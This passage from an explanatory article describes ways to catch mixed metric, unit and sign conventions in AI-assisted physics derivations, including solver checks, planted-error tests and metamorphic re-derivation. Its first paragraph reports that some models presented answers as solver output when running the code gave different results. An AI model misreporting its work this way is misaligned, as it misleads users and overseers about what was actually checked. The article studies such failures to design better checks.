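Translating a derivation for a solver can also introduce errors. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating text for a solver added assumptions with no basis in the source. The solver did correctly handle some implicit logical conditions that the models missed when reasoning directly. However, some models reported results as if a solver had produced them, although running the code gave a different answer. A convention checker should therefore run the solver outside the model's control, as the physicists who used ChatGPT for the Bethe ansatz eventually did with their energy levels.

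It should also confirm that each quoted marker appears in the derivation, which a text search can do. This catches invented quotations but not misinterpretations of real ones.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best available comparison on scientific papers. The mathematical errors included reversed signs and missing normalizations, which also typically result from mixing conventions. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, extracts mathematical statements from a paper and checks some of them with computer algebra.

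| Reviewer | Mathematical errors found in astrophysics papers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 75.6% |
| Skepthical | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence request | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions and tools | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions only | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request | 2.4% |

Tools helped Claude, but GPT-5.5 did about as well as Skepthical just by reading the paper. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 91.1 per cent of the mathematical errors and Skepthical found 77.8 per cent. The uncertainties are large, more than 10 percentage points for most of the astrophysics figures. The systems also use different models, so these results don't isolate the value of exact checking. They do show that a convention solver would have to compete with a strong model that simply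 reads the paper.

### A test with planted switches

The components exist separately: unit inference in code, software that extracts notation, and solvers that return minimal conflicts. No published system appears to combine them to infer the conventions of a physics derivation. For physics, the full procedure is only a proposal, and its accuracy is unknown.

A test could start with correct derivations and produce several versions of each:

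| Version | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Original, in the mostly minus signature | consistent |
| Whole derivation translated into mostly plus | consistent |
| One formula from the other signature, with its error carried through to the result | conflict |
| Two such formulas whose errors cancel in the result | conflict |
| Announced switch with every formula translated | consistent |
| Announced switch with one formula left untranslated | conflict |
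| Massless calculation without any signature markers | signature undetermined |

The fully translated version would show whether a checker treats the less familiar signature itself as a mistake. Each version should go to both the solver-based checker and a model that reads the whole text, with the same underlying model used for both. The checkers should be asked to review the derivation without being told that it contains an error.

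For a detection to count as correct, the model should have to name the conflicting lines. Zubeldia and colleagues grade their errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and a convention test could have similar grades, based on the distance between the conflicting lines and the number of lines needed to see the conflict. The test should also include non-standard conventions, since those caused the trouble in Schwartz's project.

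Abram warns that when one agent plants errors for another to find, someone has to verify that each change is an error and not an acceptable variation. This matters especially for conventions, because every planted line is correct under some convention. For example, replacing □φ = 0 with its mostly plus version changes nothing. Using the convention solver to approve the planted switches would favour the solver-based checker, so the test's designers should recalculate the result, or an intermediate quantity if the errors cancel.

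Scoring also needs some human work. Abram distinguishes four outcomes: finding the planted error, finding a real error that was already there, flagging a correct step, and missing the planted error. A program can recognize the first and last, but an expert has to tell the second from the third.

Testing a checker on about 250 planted switches would measure a detection rate near 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points. The test needs a similar number of consistent versions, because even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false reports than correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 derivations are mixed, a checker that finds 75 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of the consistent ones would report about 38 real conflicts and 95 false ones.

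## Checking by changing the convention

Searching a derivation for marker expressions works only if the checker recognizes them. A writer can instead check the result by recalculating it, because an observable has the same value in every convention. One way is to replace a convention with a symbol and see whether the symbol cancels. Another is to repeat the derivation in a different convention and compare the results.

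### The electric force constant as a symbol

A convention symbol is a letter that stands for an undecided convention. For electromagnetic units, the obvious choice is the constant k in Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r². It equals 1 in Gaussian units, 1/(4π) in Heaviside–Lorentz units and 1/(4πε₀) in SI. With ħ and c set to 1, the fine-structure constant is α = ke² in all three systems.

The Thomson cross-section is the power that an electron scatters, divided by the power per unit area of the incoming light. Its derivation has five steps:

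1. A light wave whose electric field has amplitude E₀ gives the electron a peak acceleration of eE₀/m. This contains no k, because the electric field is the force per unit charge in all three systems.
2. A charge with acceleration a radiates a power of (2/3)ke²a². The average of a² over a cycle is half its peak value, so the average power is ke⁴E₀²/(3m²).
3. The wave delivers an average power per unit area of E₀²/(8πk).
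4. Dividing the two gives σ = (8π/3)k²e⁴/m², or (8π/3)(ke²)²/m².
5. Substituting α = ke² gives σ = (8π/3)α²/m².

The symbol k has cancelled, as it must, because σ, α and m are all measurable. The result of step 4 still contains k, but that isn't an error, because the value of e also depends on the units.

Now suppose the writer sets k to 1 in some steps and leaves it as a symbol in the others.

| Where the writer sets k = 1 | Result | Error if k is 1/(4π) elsewhere |
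|---|---|---|
| nowhere | (8π/3)α²/m² | none |
| radiated power only | (8π/3)α²/(km²) | 4π times too large |
| incoming power only | (8π/3)α²/(km²) | 4π times too large |
| both powers | (8π/3)α²/(k²m²) | 16π² times too large |
| relation between e and α only | (8π/3)k²α²/m² | 16π² times too small |
| all three | (8π/3)α²/m² | none, because every step is Gaussian |

The fifth row is the mix that earlier made the cross-section 158 times too small. The leftover power of k helps locate the mistake, but it can't show whether the mistake is in the radiated power or the incoming power.

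Without the symbol, the mistake in the third row would give 32π²α²/(3m²), which looks like an ordinary result because the extra 4π is hard to distinguish from the other factors of π. An extra k is easy to see, so the symbol can expose a missing 4π that a check of units wouldn't catch.

If the calculation is a program, the writer can run it with two values of k, adjusting e each time so that ke² stays at 1/137. The cross-section should be the same in both runs.

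### A symbol for the metric signature

The same method works for signs. Let s be +1 for a mostly minus metric and −1 for a mostly plus one. The free wave equation is then (□ + sm²)φ = 0, with □ = s(∂²/∂t² − ∇²). For a wave of energy E and momentum **p**, this becomes

−s(E² − |**p**|²) + sm² = 0.

Dividing by s gives E² = |**p**|² + m². If the writer uses the mostly minus definition of □ but keeps s in the mass term, the result is E² = |**p**|² + sm², and the leftover s shows that the writer fixed the signature in one step.

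Checking with a sign symbol s detects fewer slips than checking with k, because s² = 1. Two slips that each leave a factor of s in the same product cancel, while two that each leave a factor of 1/k give 1/k².

### Published formulas with undecided conventions

Romão and Silva (2012), in *A resource for signs and Feynman diagrams of the Standard Model*, apply this method to the main theory of particle physics. They write each sign that varies between authors as a parameter η equal to ±1, and derive the factors for all the theory's particles and interactions in terms of these parameters. They also list the signs used in nearly 40 books and reviews. In 17 of these texts every sign is positive, while the next largest group, of 13, has three negative signs.

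To combine an article with a textbook, a reader can look up both sets of signs or infer them from a few formulas. For example, the photon's interaction with an electron gives the sign η_e, and the Z boson's gives the product ηη_Z. This product is +1 in Halzen and Martin's textbook and −1 in Peskin and Schroeder's. In electron–positron annihilation into muons, the Z term contains ηη_Z once for each vertex, so it cancels. If the writer takes one vertex from a book and leaves the other in symbolic form, ηη_Z remains in the answer, and the reader can see the mismatch that reversed the muons' directions earlier.

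One of the signs, η_G, belongs to ghosts, fictitious particles that appear only in intermediate steps. Romão and Silva note that η_G drops out of every physical result. Ghosts form closed loops with equal numbers of propagators and vertices, and each propagator and each vertex contributes one factor of η_G, so the number of factors is always even. If a derivation took the propagators from one text and the vertices from another with the opposite η_G, a loop with three vertices would change sign but a loop with two would not.

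The symbolic formulas also helped Romão and Silva find mistakes in published texts. Six of the texts give a complete set of formulas, including those for ghosts, and Romão and Silva disagreed with at least one formula in three of those six. One textbook prints the formula for the four-gluon interaction twice, and only one version matched theirs. They left out of their list any text that uses different sign choices in different parts of the theory.

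Inserting the parameters can introduce errors. Romão and Silva checked their work by confirming that the theory keeps its gauge symmetry for every choice of signs. Their formulas cover only the mostly minus metric. They explain how to convert to the conventions of one textbook that uses the mostly plus metric, but leave out two others that also differ in factors of i and 2π.

Jackson's textbook contains a similar general form of Maxwell's equations, with four constants whose values depend on the system of units. Heras and Báez (2009), in *The covariant formulation of Maxwell's equations*, reduce these to three for fields in a vacuum. Their version of Gauss's law, written in terms of k, is ∇·**E** = 4πkρ. They suggest that students solve problems without specifying the constants and choose units at the end.

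Three constants aren't enough for fields inside matter, where SI and Gaussian units define **D** and **H** differently. Heras and Báez find that a definition correct in one system is wrong in the other unless they add two more constants. *Expressing Maxwell's equations independently of the unit system* also adds two constants for matter. A writer who kept only k as a symbol could therefore still get **D** wrong, which also happens with the shortcut of setting 4πε₀ to 1.

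### A symbol in calculations by Claude

SolutionsX keeps the normalization of a potential as a symbol for the same reason. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, describes a related test for Claude agents' calculations of how the strong force affects weak decays of quarks. These calculations require a choice of gauge, which Lundstrum's setup represents with a parameter ξ in the gluon propagator. Setting ξ to 0 or 1 gives two common gauges. Choosing a gauge is different from choosing a convention for units or signs, but part of the answer must still be independent of the choice. After a known contribution is removed, the terms proportional to 1/ε, which diverge in four dimensions, must not contain ξ.

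This was one of four checks on the first calculation, which had 12 diagrams, and each check revealed problems. Claude had treated γ5 inconsistently across steps, and had used four-dimensional rules for the gamma matrices in some places and D-dimensional rules in others. These mistakes closely resemble mixed conventions, because each treatment has valid uses but the steps have to agree. Lundstrum doesn't report which check exposed which mistake.

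A second, longer calculation also kept ξ as a symbol, but the test with ξ covered only the divergent terms, so the finite part needed its own checks. One of these tested whether the finite part grew no faster than the square of the charm quark's mass, as it should. This check showed that Claude had used two notations for that mass in different sets of diagrams.

### Deriving the result again

Instead of carrying a symbol, a writer can derive the result a second time in another convention:

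1. Translate the problem and all its inputs into the new convention.
2. Have the model solve it in a new session, without access to the first derivation.
3. Use marker expressions to confirm that the second derivation follows the new convention.
4. Translate the result back and compare it with the first.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. It helps when nobody knows the correct output of a program, known as the oracle problem. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the tester compares several related runs instead of checking each output against a known answer. For example, a program that finds the shortest walking route between two towns should give the same distance if the user swaps the start and the destination. *NOETHER* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 paper by Chen and colleagues and notes that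 international standards for software testing have included it since 2022.

A metamorphic relation specifies how the output must respond to a change in the input. Changing the convention must leave an observable the same and change other quantities in a known way. In de Sitter space with a positive Einstein sign, switching the signature from mostly minus to mostly plus changes the scalar curvature from −12H² to 12H², so an unchanged value would be an error.

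Researchers have applied metamorphic testing to language models' reasoning. *LGMT* (2026) replaces a logical statement with an equivalent one and checks whether the model reaches the same verdict. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven open models 19 problems in physics, mathematics and other subjects, along with versions in which the wording, the order of the facts or the setting was changed. They counted a response as stable if its textual similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, meeting this threshold in 79.6 per cent of cases, and Hermes-4-70B met it in 50.7 per cent.

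Stability is different from accuracy, though. Hermes-4-70B's solutions were closer to the references on average, with a similarity of 0.667 against 0.514 for the Qwen model. A test of conventions would also have to compare the formulas themselves, since textual similarity has the same weakness as the ROUGE score described earlier.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. In some versions they changed only the variable names. One set of names was deliberately misleading; for example, a volume was called "surfacearea". Renaming made the median model fail on 40 per cent of the problems it had solved in their original form.

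Overall accuracy fell by only a few percentage points, so the models must also have solved some renamed problems that they had failed originally. Part of the 40 per cent may be ordinary variation between runs. Hao and colleagues also rewrote the problems to change the setting and the answer but not the plan of the proof, and the median model failed the rewritten versions of 70 per cent of the problems it had solved. Changing a convention falls between renaming and rewriting, because it changes the equations but not the physical answer.

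No published study appears to have changed the conventions of a physics problem, had a model derive the result again, and reported how often the two results disagreed. These percentages are therefore only indirect evidence of what such a test would show.

### When the two results agree but are wrong

A second derivation tests the first only if the model keeps to the new convention. Schwartz, in *vibe physics*, describes Claude reverting to its default convention even with written instructions. If the first derivation used the default and the second returns to it from the first line, the model has repeated the same calculation, and any mistake can recur. If it returns partway through, the second derivation mixes conventions, and its disagreement with the first may lead the writer to suspect a correct result. Checking the markers in the second derivation guards against both problems.

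Two derivations in different conventions can also agree on a wrong result if both use a formula that neither has translated into its own convention. Suppose both take R = 12H² for de Sitter space from memory. The first uses a mostly minus metric and a positive Einstein sign, and the second reverses both choices. The correct value is −12H² in both conventions. Both derivations then give a scalar field the same wrong effective squared mass as in the earlier de Sitter example.

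Reversing only the metric would have exposed this mistake, because R = 12H² is correct for a mostly plus metric with a positive Einstein sign. Changing one convention at a time is therefore safer. Each re-derivation tests only the convention it changes, so changing the signature won't reveal a Gaussian charge in a Heaviside–Lorentz formula.

Agreement between two derivations is weaker evidence for a sign than for a numerical factor, because two wrong signs always match. Suppose each derivation has a 10 per cent chance of getting the sign wrong. If the errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so about 1.2 per cent of matching results are wrong. If half the errors come from a formula that causes a sign error in both derivations, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and about 5.6 per cent of matching results are wrong.

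Using different software makes the calculations only partly independent. *FeynFacet* (2026), which describes AI agents for strong-force calculations, compares three separate programs for the algebra of spin and colour. The later steps share programs, so they need other checks. Lundstrum made a more independent comparison with a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude. Once the calculation had passed the earlier checks, their results agreed on the first comparison.

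Correct derivations can also appear to disagree if the compared quantity depends on the convention, as the scalar curvature and the sign of a single diagram do. A writer should translate such quantities into the same convention before comparing them, or compare an observable instead. The calculated value of an observable can still change slightly with the renormalization scheme, as seen earlier for electron–positron annihilation.

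### Repairing a mixed derivation

If a test reveals mixed conventions, the writer should find the line that combines the two conventions, convert one formula to match the other, and recompute everything that depends on it. If the derivation states its conventions, the formula to convert is usually the one that doesn't follow them. Otherwise the writer can convert either formula, and it is easier to convert the one that fewer later lines use.

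Multiplying the final answer by the missing factor leaves the intermediate lines wrong for anyone who reuses them, and it works only if the error affects the whole result equally. If a sign error affects only the interference between the photon and the Z boson, for instance, no overall factor can correct the result.

A correction to the final answer can also hide a second error. In the earlier starlight example, a mismatched inverse Fourier transform makes the deflection 15.7 times too large. If the writer also uses Newton's theory, which halves the deflection, the result is 13.8 arcseconds instead of 1.75.

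Dividing by 7.9 gives the measured value, but this factor corrects for both a convention error and a mistake in the physics. If the writer applies the adjusted formula to a particle much slower than light, the answer is twice what it should be, because Newton's theory needs no extra factor of 2 at low speeds. Correcting the transform instead gives 0.875 arcseconds for light, which is still half the measured value, so the writer knows to keep looking for another mistake.

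When a check fails, *FeynFacet* returns to an earlier stage of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues record the premises and dependencies of each step when they prepare solutions for PHYRD. If a result disagrees with its source or a definition changes, they recheck the steps that depend on it.

A model may not do this unprompted. Schwartz found that Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he had to tell it to check again until it found nothing new. After fixing mixed conventions, the writer should also repeat the whole test, starting with the original inputs.
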